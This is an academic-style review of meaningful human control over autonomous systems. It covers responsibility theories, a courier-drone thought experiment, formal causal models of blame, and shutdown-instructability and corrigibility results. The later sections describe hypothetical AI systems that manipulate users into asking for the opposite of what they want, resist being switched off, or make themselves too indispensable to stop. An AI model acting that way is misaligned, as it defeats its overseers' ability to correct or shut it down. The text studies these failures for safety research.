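The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Suppose you are watching a Wimbledon final that Roger Federer is about to win. You go to make coffee, come back to see him serving for the match, and switch off the television, sure that he is the champion. In fact rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final, which he also won. Play later resumes and he wins again. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if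 it would change with the facts. Similarly, a system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently were the reason different. (Himmelreich's robust tracking control is another idea, since it links an outcome to an order, whatever the reasons behind the order.)

The tracing condition requires the same person to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this leaves a responsibility gap, because no individual understands both.

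Neither condition requires anyone to be able to stop the system while it runs. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, believe that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, because they will then use such weapons only where the weapons behave as intended. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that the person in control can be far away in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law in that battle and whether the enemy could take it over. An order to consider all this does not give the general the understanding that the tracing condition requires.

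### Immediate and distant reasons

A person usually has several reasons for wanting a machine to do something. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange these reasons by how closely they bear on what the machine does. A driver may want her car to steer right to leave the motorway, so that she can get home, sleep well and do her job properly the next day. Her intention to steer right is immediate, or "proximal". Her plans are more distant, or "distal", and the laws and values of her society are more distant still. Distant reasons are usually more complex and affect the car through more immediate ones. A reason's place in this order matters more than how long the machine takes to respond. If a rover on Mars responds to an engineer's intention to avoid a crater after a 14-minute delay, it is still responding to an immediate reason.

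Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to dual-mode cars, which a person can drive or leave to drive themselves. In 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it was built to respond to his immediate intentions. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond adequately to that. It failed to recognise the lorry, and it did not detect earlier that he was in no state to take over. If it had, it could have slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. They conclude that a working brake is not enough for meaningful human control, and that more automation can increase such control if it makes the car respond better to the relevant reasons.

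This conclusion is surprising, and it may confuse control with safety. An airbag serves a driver's intention to survive, but it does not give him more control over the car. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could answer that an airbag inflates regardless of what the driver wants, whereas a system under his control responds to what he wants. This is a good answer, but it also applies to a car that stops by the roadside whenever its driver seems inattentive. Such a car makes him safer without giving him control, unless it would do something else if he had other plans.

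They suggest that a car could follow a simple rule and respond to the most immediate reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In one of their stories, Lucy is driving by hand in thick fog when her car swerves round a wreck that she can't see. It overrides her intention to drive straight ahead because she also plans to get home alive. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and realises that he ought to help, but tries to drive away. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. It follows a legal duty to rescue people, which overrides both his immediate intention and his plan to go home.

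On Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account, John's car could well be under meaningful human control, even though the only human in it can't stop it from pulling over. The people who made the law would have the relevant control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for cars like John's, and that other rules could give drivers more freedom.

### One drone and four accidents

Suppose a courier company's software launches drones that fly across a town. A supervisor chooses their routes each morning and watches the flights. One drone flies low across a park and injures a jogger. The supervisor knows that flying over the park saves a few minutes but is dangerous.

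The accident could happen in four ways, depending on whether the drone is stoppable and whether it is aligned. It is stoppable if she sees the jogger in time and has a working button that would make it land, and unstoppable if trees have blocked its radio signal. It is aligned if it crosses the park because she chose that route to save time, and misaligned if she told it to go round the park but a software fault sent it across. "Aligned" here means that the drone does what she wants, which may not be what she has reason to want.

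If the drone is stoppable and aligned, and she watches it fly at the jogger without pressing the button, she is responsible on either kind of account. The injury depended causally on both her choice of route and her failure to act. On the tracking account, the drone followed her plan and would have stopped if she had intended it to, and she understood what it might do.

Making the aligned drone unstoppable changes little. The jogger would have been safe if the person who planned the drone's route had chosen another one, so the planner still had causal influence over the injury. The drone still followed her plan, and she still understood the danger, so the case also meets the tracking and tracing conditions. She is responsible even though nobody could have prevented the injury during the drone's last minute in the air. Himmelreich would say that she controlled the risk rather than the injury,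 but he would also hold her responsible for taking that risk.

The two accounts differ when the drone is stoppable and misaligned. On a causal account, the supervisor is responsible for letting the drone hit the jogger, because pressing the button would have prevented it, but she is not responsible for the route. On the tracking account, the drone resembles the Tesla. It would have responded to her immediate intention to stop, but it did not follow her plan, so it was not fully under her control. She still bears some blame, since she saw the danger, could have ended it and did nothing. This is compatible with the tracking account, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count people as parts of the system and expect them to respond to reasons too. But the tracking account also gives an investigator reason to examine whoever built a drone that does not follow its route, whom the investigator might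 overlook after finding somebody with a button. If the supervisor was watching forty drones and had one second to react, she had no real ability to intervene, and she has a good excuse on both accounts.

When the drone is unstoppable and misaligned, she is ordinarily not responsible, because she chose a safe route and could do nothing once the drone left it. That would change if she had known about the fault and kept quiet. The maker's engineers had causal influence because they wrote the software. If they deliberately made it ignore long routes to save the battery, the drone tracked their reasons, so they were in control of it. But if no reasonable test would have found the fault, they had causal influence but were not to blame, and under the tracking account, nobody was in control.

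### Whether either can exist without the other

These accidents suggest a short argument that the ability to intervene and alignment are different things:

1. A person can be able to stop a drone that does not do what she wants.
2. A drone can do what a person wants when she is unable to stop it.
3. If each of two things can exist without the other, they are different things.
4. So the ability to intervene is different from alignment.

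The argument is valid, but premise 2 depends on when the person is unable to intervene. The supervisor couldn't stop the drone over the park, but she could have chosen another route that morning. If the ability to intervene includes earlier opportunities, the drone is not an example of alignment without that ability. An example would need a supervisor who never had any say. The company might have fixed all the routes, for instance, and she might happen to like them. Such cases are clearly possible, so premise 2 is true and the conclusion follows.

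This shows less than it may seem to, because alignment could differ from the ability to intervene simply because it isn't a kind of control. For example, good weather fits the goals of a person who has planned a picnic, even though she doesn't control the weather.

Someone who thinks that alignment can be control will answer that alignment counts only if the drone would have acted differently had her goals been different, which is what tracking requires. This excludes the weather and the fixed routes. But someone who holds the causal view can reply that if what the drone does depends on her goals, then she influences it. On this view, choosing a route and pressing a button are earlier and later ways of exercising the same causal influence.

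To test the reply, suppose that the company trains its supervisors and programs its drones from the same manual. If the manual had recommended longer routes, both the supervisor and the drone would have favoured them, so in one sense the drone's behaviour varies with her goals. But if only she had changed her mind, the drone would have flown the same way, so she has no influence over it. The condition "if her goals had been different" therefore has to mean that her goals change while the manual stays the same. Read this way, it does imply that she has influence.

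A harder case is a drone whose software infers what she wants without asking her. It detects that she cycles through the park every morning, concludes that she likes shortcuts, and flies the same way. The route depends on something she does, so she has causal influence over it, but she doesn't know it. It would be unfair to blame her for the jogger's injury, because she doesn't understand how the system works and so doesn't meet the tracing condition. A causal account needs a similar knowledge requirement.

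The reply is therefore mostly right. When alignment gives a particular person control, it does so because she influences the system, though influence alone doesn't make her responsible. But influencing a machine beforehand still differs from being able to intervene later. Someone who sets a machine's goals in advance has to foresee what it will meet, whereas someone who can intervene can use what she learns in the meantime. For example, the jogger was not in the park when the supervisor chose the route.

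### Accidental, designed and updated alignment

A system can also be aligned for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was only detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone might avoid a park only because its sensors register dense foliage as a wall. It would do exactly what its supervisor wants all summer, then fly over the joggers when the leaves fall in November. Its summer record would not show that the alignment was accidental. A test that changed what mattered, for instance by moving the people to a street without trees, would have revealed it.

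Alignment is designed when somebody builds or sets up a system to serve a person's goals. The drone then avoids the park because the person wants it to avoid people, and it would have been set up differently if she had wanted something else. But the drone serves the goals she had when it was set up. If she later decides that it should also avoid a school, it will keep following her old wishes, and she has almost no control over it by then.

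If a system keeps finding out what a person wants and adjusts to it, its alignment with her goals comes close to giving her the ability to intervene. Pressing a stop button tells a drone that she now wants it on the ground, and on Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale an intention to stop is an immediate reason like any other. A drone that tracked her reasons perfectly, including her most recent ones, would usually land when she asked it to.

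However, it would not always do so. Suppose she panics and presses the button while the drone is above a crowded playground. A drone that follows her immediate intention lands among the children, while one that follows her more distant wish not to hurt anyone flies on to an empty field. The second drone may be better aligned with what she wants overall, but she can't stop it at will. So even updated alignment differs from the ability to intervene if the machine selects which of her wishes to follow. The drone that flies on is safer as long as it assesses such situations better than she does. If it has mistaken an empty car park for a playground, she can't correct it.

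### Control as setting and achieving goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat intervention and alignment as parts of the same ability. They define control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" and achieve them reliably. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. They also exclude success by chance alone, so a summer of flights that were safe by accident would not count as control.

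On their account, a person or organisation in control needs four things:

- It must be able to set goals and to change them.
- It needs a working "control loop", in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings present, which they call "requisite variety". A heating system that works perfectly but is too weak for a blizzard does not control the temperature.
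- The goals of its parts must be sufficiently aligned with its own.

One example in the literature is a delivery company that leaves the steering of its lorries to the drivers, but sets routes and schedules and offers bonuses so that drivers who pursue their own goals also serve the company's. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter as long as he plays outside working hours. But if bad weather closes a road, the instruction to deliver a load by that road no longer serves the company's purposes, and the company has to notice this and issue a new one. The company therefore has to intervene to maintain alignment. Being able to intervene isn't enough, however, since a company whose drivers all ignored their schedules could order every lorry to stop and still deliver nothing.

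They also describe a trade-off in which strict rules keep a driver aligned with the company but can leave him unable to deal with the unexpected. The same would be true of a drone that is never allowed to leave its planned route, even to avoid a crane.

Their definition works well for judging whether a company can get what it wants. It is less useful for assigning responsibility, because it concerns control over goals, and people also cause harm unrelated to their goals. A courier company that wants only punctual deliveries could meet all four conditions while its drones regularly injured joggers. It would be in control in this sense, but whether it was responsible for the injuries would depend on its influence over them and on what it knew. Chin and colleagues also leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about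 who is in control.

Whether alignment could replace the ability to intervene also depends on why people value control. According to Chin and colleagues, the philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2022 that control has several dimensions (it can be direct or indirect, and robust or not) and that it isn't always good. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AI might also be undesirable. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited but considerable control over AI is desirable. If the supervisor values control only because it prevents injuries, a drone that reliably avoided people by itself would serve her just as well as a stop button. If she also values running the operation herself, she would lose something, though the joggers would be just as safe.

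### Control through prior specification

Being able to stop every action a system takes doesn't guarantee control over what it does over time. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a software agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour, so there would be little point in having it if she had to approve each one. Over a week, it turns down a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason such as a full diary. But most of the declined requests come from students, and she considers it her job to supervise them. Even if she could have reversed each decision, no single one would have given her a reason to.

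Baum and colleagues propose "anticipatory oversight", in which a person controls an agent mainly before it acts. The person writes a "normative agenda" that states the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she reads the agent's records and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues regard this as a practical way to make a system track distant reasons. It supplements intervention, because the agent must still call a human in the circumstances the agenda specifies.

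The drone's supervisor could tell it to avoid crowded places, to put people's safety ahead of punctuality, and to hover and call her whenever its sensors disagree. These instructions cover much more than a route would. They also make her responsible for more, because she can no longer say that she only chose a route.

On their account, someone in this position has "strict moral answerability", meaning that she owes an explanation for any harm her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. Whether she is also to blame depends on whether she can justify or excuse what happened. If she wrote a careless agenda or never read the records, she may be to blame. If she was careful and the software failed to follow the agenda, the provider has to answer for it, and she may have to as well. As with Himmelreich's commanders, this ensures that someone owes an explanation, but not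 that anyone deserves blame.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an agenda might create an illusion of control. A company could keep impressive documents and inspection logs that have no effect on what its agents do. The obvious test is to change the agenda and see whether the agent behaves differently. If it doesn't, the agenda records its writer's wishes but gives her no influence over the agent.

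### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons but does not specify whose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad goals. In their example, a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon tracks her reasons, and she is clearly to blame.

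Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that this way of thinking conflates two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, usually a combination of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. This distinction is separate from the one between immediate and distant reasons, because a driver can be wrong both about whether to turn right and about whether getting home early will help her career.

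Veluwenkamp thinks that systems should track normative reasons, and that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are wrong to write about intentions and plans. He argues that the tracking condition gets much of its appeal from theories of individual responsibility, which concern normative reasons. A manipulated person may act on her own beliefs and desires, but she is not in control, because she fails to respond to the good reasons against what she is doing.

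This changes the verdict on the drone that crossed the park because the supervisor wanted to save time. The drone tracked her motivating reasons, but it did not respond to the danger to joggers, which was a strong normative reason to go round. If tracking requires a response to normative reasons, the drone was not under meaningful human control, even though the supervisor got what she wanted and is clearly to blame. Veluwenkamp's view can probably accommodate this case. An ordinary criminal is responsible because he can respond to good reasons, even though he ignores them. The supervisor had the same ability, and through her, so did the system that included her and the drone.

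Veluwenkamp himself raises a deeper difficulty, which is that some normative reasons may be agent-neutral, meaning that they are reasons for everyone. Many consequentialists believe that all reasons are. Anyone has a reason to redirect a drone that might injure someone, so a drone that responds to this reason is not responding to the supervisor's reasons in particular. It would have gone round the park regardless of who was supervising it or what she wanted, so tracking cannot show who is responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that anyone who uses tracking to assign responsibility has to reject the view that all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

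Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda belong to a person because of her role. The research leader has a special reason to make time for her students because she is their supervisor. Baum and colleagues accept that this restricts the account to cases where somebody has such a role. But then we identify who is responsible mainly by her role, and the fact that the system tracks her reasons adds little. This also limits the earlier claim that alignment is a form of influence. A system's alignment with what a person actually wants can be a way for her to influence it, but alignment with what she has reason to want need not be, because the facts that give her a reason may not depend on her.

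Reasons may also fail to settle what to do, a problem Kozlovski (2025) calls "reasons underdetermination". Suppose that a drone can carry urgent medicine to only one of two patients, and the reasons for helping each are equally good, or so different in kind that nobody can rank them. Whichever patient the drone chooses, it will have acted in line with the reasons and so met the tracking condition, but the other patient will go without. A person facing this choice could commit to one patient and answer for it, but if the machine picks, nobody has made that commitment or answers for the choice.

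Letting the supervisor decide would solve this if there is time. Otherwise, she can settle it in advance, for example by setting the drone to serve the nearer patient or to pick at random. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who knowingly decides an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept responsibility for the result. The same should be true of someone who knowingly lets a drone choose at random. However, if the need for such choices was not foreseen, nobody decided how the drone should make them.

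### Systems that go on changing

Many systems continue to change after people begin to use them. They may learn from experience or receive new software, and the people and places around them change as well. This provides an argument that such systems must remain correctable:

1. A system that is aligned now may become misaligned as it, its surroundings or people's goals change.
2. Nobody can foresee all of these changes and provide for them beforehand.
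3. So people can keep the system aligned only if they can find out that it has gone wrong and correct it.

This requires what Baum and colleagues call "modifiability", meaning that when someone revises the agenda, the revision reaches the system reliably and soon enough to matter. If inspectors find a fault every week but the maker needs a year to retrain the software, the company will be unable to prevent injuries from faults it already knows about. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, similarly, a person who can no longer change a system's goals has lost part of her control, even if the system still serves the old goals perfectly.

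Some systems can notice and correct their own mistakes to a degree, so a critic could deny the last step. But a system that misunderstands what people want may well judge its corrections by the same misunderstanding, while someone outside it has at least a chance of noticing the error. People make bad corrections too, and some have bad goals, so it also matters who is allowed to make changes and who checks them. These risks are a reason to restrict people's power to correct the system, but not to abolish it.

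The argument doesn't show that somebody must be able to interrupt every action. How quickly people need to be able to intervene depends on how fast the system can go wrong and whether anyone can undo the damage. Correcting a drone overnight is probably enough if it gradually starts to fly a little too close to houses, but not if it might drop a heavy parcel on someone this afternoon.

A company that knowingly releases a system that can no longer be corrected is still responsible for that choice. Baum and colleagues think people should postpone using a high-risk agent until they can build one that meets their requirements, including modifiability.

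## Formal models of influence, obedience and shared causation

The disputes about the patrolling weapon, the poisoned lake and the drone over the park all depend on what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Philosophers mostly settle such questions by describing a case and appealing to the reader's judgement. Some logicians and computer scientists instead write the case down as variables and rules, and calculate the answer. With such a model they can prove that one kind of control implies another, or that one kind can exist without the other, but not that the model fits the real case.

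### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a list of variables, with equations for how each one depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the method with a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let F be 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough to start a fire, then F = max(L, M), the larger of the two values. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, then F = min(L, M). Factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, determine L and M.

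The equations are directional. Dropping the match (M) can change whether the forest burns (F), but starting the fire another way does not change whether the arsonist drops the match. To find out what would have happened without the match, we replace the equation for M with M = 0, leave the other equations alone and solve them again. This replacement is called an intervention. If lightning also struck, the forest still burns without the match when either cause was enough, but not when the fire needed both.

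An intervention in this sense is only a step in a calculation. We can set any variable to 0 on paper, even one that nobody could have changed in reality, so a formal intervention is no evidence that a person could have intervened.

### Degree of responsibility

The obvious test of whether an act caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails in cases of overdetermination, such as when two commanders independently order the same strike. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) proposed grading an act by how far it was from being decisive. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on it. A decisive act scores 1, and an act that was not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single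 vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters scores 1.

Suppose that an autonomous weapon attacks a convoy after two officers, Ana and Ben, have both approved the attack. There are two ways the weapon could be set up:

- **Either approval is enough.** Ana's approval was not decisive, because Ben's would have launched the attack anyway. One change, Ben's refusal, would have made hers decisive. N is therefore 1, and she scores 1/2. So does Ben.
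- **The weapon needs both approvals.** Ana could have prevented the attack by refusing, and so could Ben. N is 0 for each of them, and each scores 1.

The scores are not shares of a fixed amount, since they add up to 1 in one set-up, 2 in the other, and 11/6 in the 11–0 election. Ana's score of 1 means that the attack depended on her, but it could also have depended equally on Ben.

The measure gives a sensible result where robust tracking control gives none. It assigns a score of 1/2 to each of the two commanders and to each of the three people who poisoned the lake.

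It is less clear that responsibility should fall because somebody else was ready to do the same thing. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often doesn't reduce liability for this reason. Suppose two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and one rock would have been enough to break it. Each scores 1/2, but if Billy has no money, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. The measure also doesn't account for how many people took part, since a lone voter who decides an election 1–0 scores the same as a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 result. "Degree of criticality" would have been a better name for the measure, as Chockler and Halpern suggest it might.

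The scores also depend on how much detail the model contains. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle a moment before Billy's would have. If the model records only who threw, both children score 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's throw is not a cause and he scores 0. Suzy then scores 1 if we may consider a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, and 1/2 if we rule that out because his aim is perfect. Likewise, if the weapon launched as soon as Ana approved, Ben would score 0 in a more detailed model, even though he was as willing as Ana to attack the convoy.

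Chockler and Halpern's definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they consider both necessary for moral judgements. For example, if a strike needs both software's recommendation and an analyst's approval, the analyst scores 1 whether she studied the evidence for an hour or approved the strike without reading it. She had the power to prevent the strike in both cases, but the score doesn't measure whether her job gave her a real chance to use that power.

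### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, to take account of what a person knew. Someone's degree of blame for an outcome is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each was. For example, suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. They know that one rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but they don't know which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each thought it 10% likely that his rifle was the live one, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

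Averaging can reverse the order of the scores. Suppose that when Ana approves the attack, she thinks there is an even chance that Ben will approve it too. If either approval is enough, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 if he approves and 1 if he doesn't, so her degree of blame is the average, 3/4. If the weapon needs both approvals, her degree of responsibility is 1 if he approves and 0 if he refuses, because then there is no attack. Her degree of blame is then 1/2. Once both have approved, she has more responsibility if both approvals were needed but more blame if either was enough, because in that case she had more reason to expect her approval to lead to an attack.

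An agent's degree of blame also depends on whether it is calculated from the beliefs the agent held or the beliefs the agent should have held. A doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he believed. A lawyer might reply that the danger was in the medical literature and that he should have checked, and his blame is high given what he should have believed. Chockler and Halpern's formula can be applied to either set of beliefs, but it doesn't determine which to use. That choice usually matters more than the arithmetic, and it also arises when an operator overestimates a self-driving car.

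In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use structural causal models to assign responsibility when people work with AI. They argue that existing methods tend to put too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome, so they adjust for what each agent was expected to know. This works better for cases like the doctor's, but someone still has to decide what each agent could reasonably be expected to know.

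### Shares that add up

Some purposes, such as dividing the cost of compensation, require shares of a fixed total. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate these shares with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces. Their example has two autonomous cars, here called red and blue, approaching a junction in snow. If it brakes, the red car has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the blue car has a 0.6 chance. At least one car must stop to avoid a crash, but neither brakes, so they crash.

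If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Mu and Najib treat this as nobody's responsibility, which leaves 0.88 to divide between the cars. They start from the case where both cars do their best to avoid a crash, switch them one at a time to what they actually did, and note how much each switch raises the chance of a crash. If the red car switches first, the chance rises from 0.12 to 0.6, because only the blue car is still braking. If it switches second, the chance rises from 0.2 to 1. The red car's share is the average of these two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The blue car's increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its share is 0.24. The red car has the larger share because it was better able to prevent the crash.

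This method gives Ana and Ben 1/2 each, whether the weapon needed one approval or two. The shares add up to the total, but they don't show that either officer could have prevented the attack alone when both approvals were needed. A court might prefer Mu and Najib's numbers for dividing a bill, but an engineer who wants to know whether an officer's refusal would have stopped the weapon needs Chockler and Halpern's.

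Linking responsibility to ability has the awkward consequence that neglect can reduce an agent's share. Suppose the blue car's owner has let its brakes wear out, so that it can never stop. The same calculation now gives the blue car 0 and the red car 0.8. The blue car's share falls because the model contains only the choice at the junction, where braking would have made no difference. We can correct this by adding the owner's earlier decision not to repair the brakes as a move in the game, but only if the modeller thinks to include it. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility.

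### Seeing to it that another agent acts

Logicians who study action often use a "seeing to it that" (STIT) operator. In deliberative STIT, a person sees to it that something happens if her choice guarantees it, whatever everyone else does, and it was not already inevitable. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) calls this active responsibility. In the same paper, an agent has passive responsibility for an outcome if it happened and the agent had another strategy that would have prevented it, given how everything else in fact behaved. Passive responsibility is "inexcusable" if the other strategy would have been at least as good at avoiding the outcome however everything else had behaved.

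If a supervisor watches a drone fly into a jogger and does not press her stop button, she has passive responsibility for the jogger's injury. That responsibility is inexcusable if pressing the button could never have made such an injury more likely. But she may have an excuse if the button might have dropped the drone on somebody else in the park, even though pressing it would in fact have been harmless.

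Active responsibility is a poor fit for people who act through autonomous systems, because they rarely guarantee what the system will do. Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor extended STIT logic to cover influence over another agent's choice. Their basic idea is that one agent influences another by arranging things so that the other's rational choices, meaning the ones that best serve its preferences, all lead to a certain result. Leaving out the notation for time, we can write this as:

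[s](r → [d]φ)

Here [s] stands for "the supervisor sees to it that", [d] for "the drone sees to it that", r for "the drone chooses rationally" and φ for the result. In words, the supervisor sees to it that if the drone chooses rationally, the drone will see to it that φ.

For example, suppose the drone prefers the fastest route that its map permits, and the supervisor can mark the park as closed. If she does, every route the drone could rationally choose goes round the park, so she has influenced it to keep away from the joggers. If she leaves the park open, the drone's only rational choice is to fly across it. Because she can influence the drone in either direction, it is natural to say that she controls whether the joggers are safe.

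The supervisor is causally responsible for the drone's flight across the park if she influenced it to go that way, or if she could have influenced it to go around it and did not. Normative responsibility also requires a norm, such as a company rule that supervisors must close the park on busy days. If no rule or moral duty required her to close it, she contributed to the injury without breaching any norm.

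The formula covers only what the drone does if it chooses rationally. A drone with a software fault may fly over the park after she has closed it, and the formula is still true, so influence does not guarantee what the drone will do. The definition is also harder to apply to a system that has learned its preferences from data than to a drone that follows a known rule, because we may not know which choices are rational for the learned system.

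### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study the conditions a system and a human must meet for the human to control whether the system shuts down. They model the interaction as a causal diagram with five main variables: the system's initial decision about how to behave, whether the human then asks it to shut down, the system's decision about how to respond, whether it shuts down, and the human's utility. Utility measures how well things go by the human's own values, with 0 as the acceptable level.

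A system is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human asks it to shut down, it certainly does. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 means that the system shuts down and H = 0 is the request. The "do" marks an intervention, so the condition also covers requests that the human would never in fact have made.
- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the system carry on would be worse on average. The system must behave in such a way that this is always true.
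- **Caution.** Shutting the system down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable system is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever carrying on would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. So the human does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would be too harmful.

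The guarantee concerns averages, so individuals can still be harmed. It also allows some manipulation. A system that is curing cancer might persuade people to give it more computing power, and a vigilant human would let it continue as long as the benefits outweighed the harm. Instructability depends on the human as well as the system, since an obedient system is not instructable if it leaves its overseer too poorly informed to be vigilant.

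### Shutdown alignment

Constant supervision is often impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define a system that needs no instruction. A system is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever continuing would be worse for the human, judged by the information the human has. "Aligned" means serving what the human wants, which may differ from what the human asks for. Shutdown alignment also guarantees a benefit to the human if the system is cautious.

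Carey and Everitt illustrate the difference between shutdown alignment and shutdown instructability with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose the conversation is worth 1 to the half of its users who enjoy it and -1 to the other half, whose time it wastes, while shutdown is worth 0 to everybody. An honest, obedient chatbot stays on for the users who enjoy it and shuts down for the rest, so its average value is 1/2. A second chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It also stays on only for the users who enjoy it, so it also averages 1/2 and is shutdown aligned. But it is not shutdown instructable, because it carries on when a user tells it to stop.

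Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable system is shutdown aligned. Instructability requires both a working stop button and a human who always uses it when necessary, so the case of the drone that was stoppable but misaligned doesn't contradict this result. A system can be obedient without being aligned. For example, an obedient chatbot will keep wasting a user's evening if she doesn't notice how much time she is losing and so never tells it to stop.

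Alignment can also imply a form of instructability. Carey and Everitt consider a cautious, aligned system that can reliably shut itself down, does not shut down every time, and is uncertain about the human's values in the relevant cases. They prove that such a system must leave the human vigilant and obey every shutdown request that actually arises. They call this weak instructability because it places no conditions on requests that never arise. The uncertainty condition matters because a system that already knows what the human wants does not need the human's instructions to be aligned.

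The two kinds of system differ most clearly when people change their minds. Carey and Everitt call a system non-obstructive if, after a change in the human's values and behaviour, the human would still do at least as well with it as with shutdown. They prove that a system is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the human's vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The manipulative chatbot is obstructive. If a user comes to care only about whether it obeys her, it still does the opposite of what she asks, so her utility is −1, whereas shutdown would give her 0. This supports the view that the ability to intervene has a value of its own, because it protects people whose goals may change in ways the system does not expect.

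### Obedient systems and fallible people

Carey and Everitt found that none of three earlier proposals for building controllable systems reliably produces shutdown instructability. Two of them, utility indifference and causal indifference, adjust a system's goals so that it has no reason to influence whether someone asks it to shut down, but it may still mislead people as a side effect of pursuing its task. In the third, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers a person's values from her behavior and then serves those values. In one example, such a system manipulates a person and corrects for the distortion it expects this to cause in her behavior. If its theory of how she reacts to manipulation is wrong, her expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 under a system that leaves her alone and follows her instructions.

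Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises a reward while keeping to the three conditions. It works in theory, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing the human's utility function, and anyone who knew that could build a machine to maximise it directly, with much less need for instructions. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and treat their definitions mainly as standards for judging more practical methods, such as training systems to explain their plans or to prefer reversible actions.

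Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to make an assistant "corrigible", meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, without needing a full account of human values. He gives the assistant five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can outweigh the goals above it. He proves that the best policy is always to wait in a one-round game where the assistant can act, switch itself off or wait for the human's decision.

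Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. A corrigible assistant can do more harm than good on average, and a beneficial one can resist shutdown. This is consistent with Carey and Everitt's result, because an assistant that accepts correction may not receive the right correction. To prove that his own assistant is beneficial, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution. Although his design specifies obedience without reference to human values, its benefit therefore still depends on a human who knows when to stop it.

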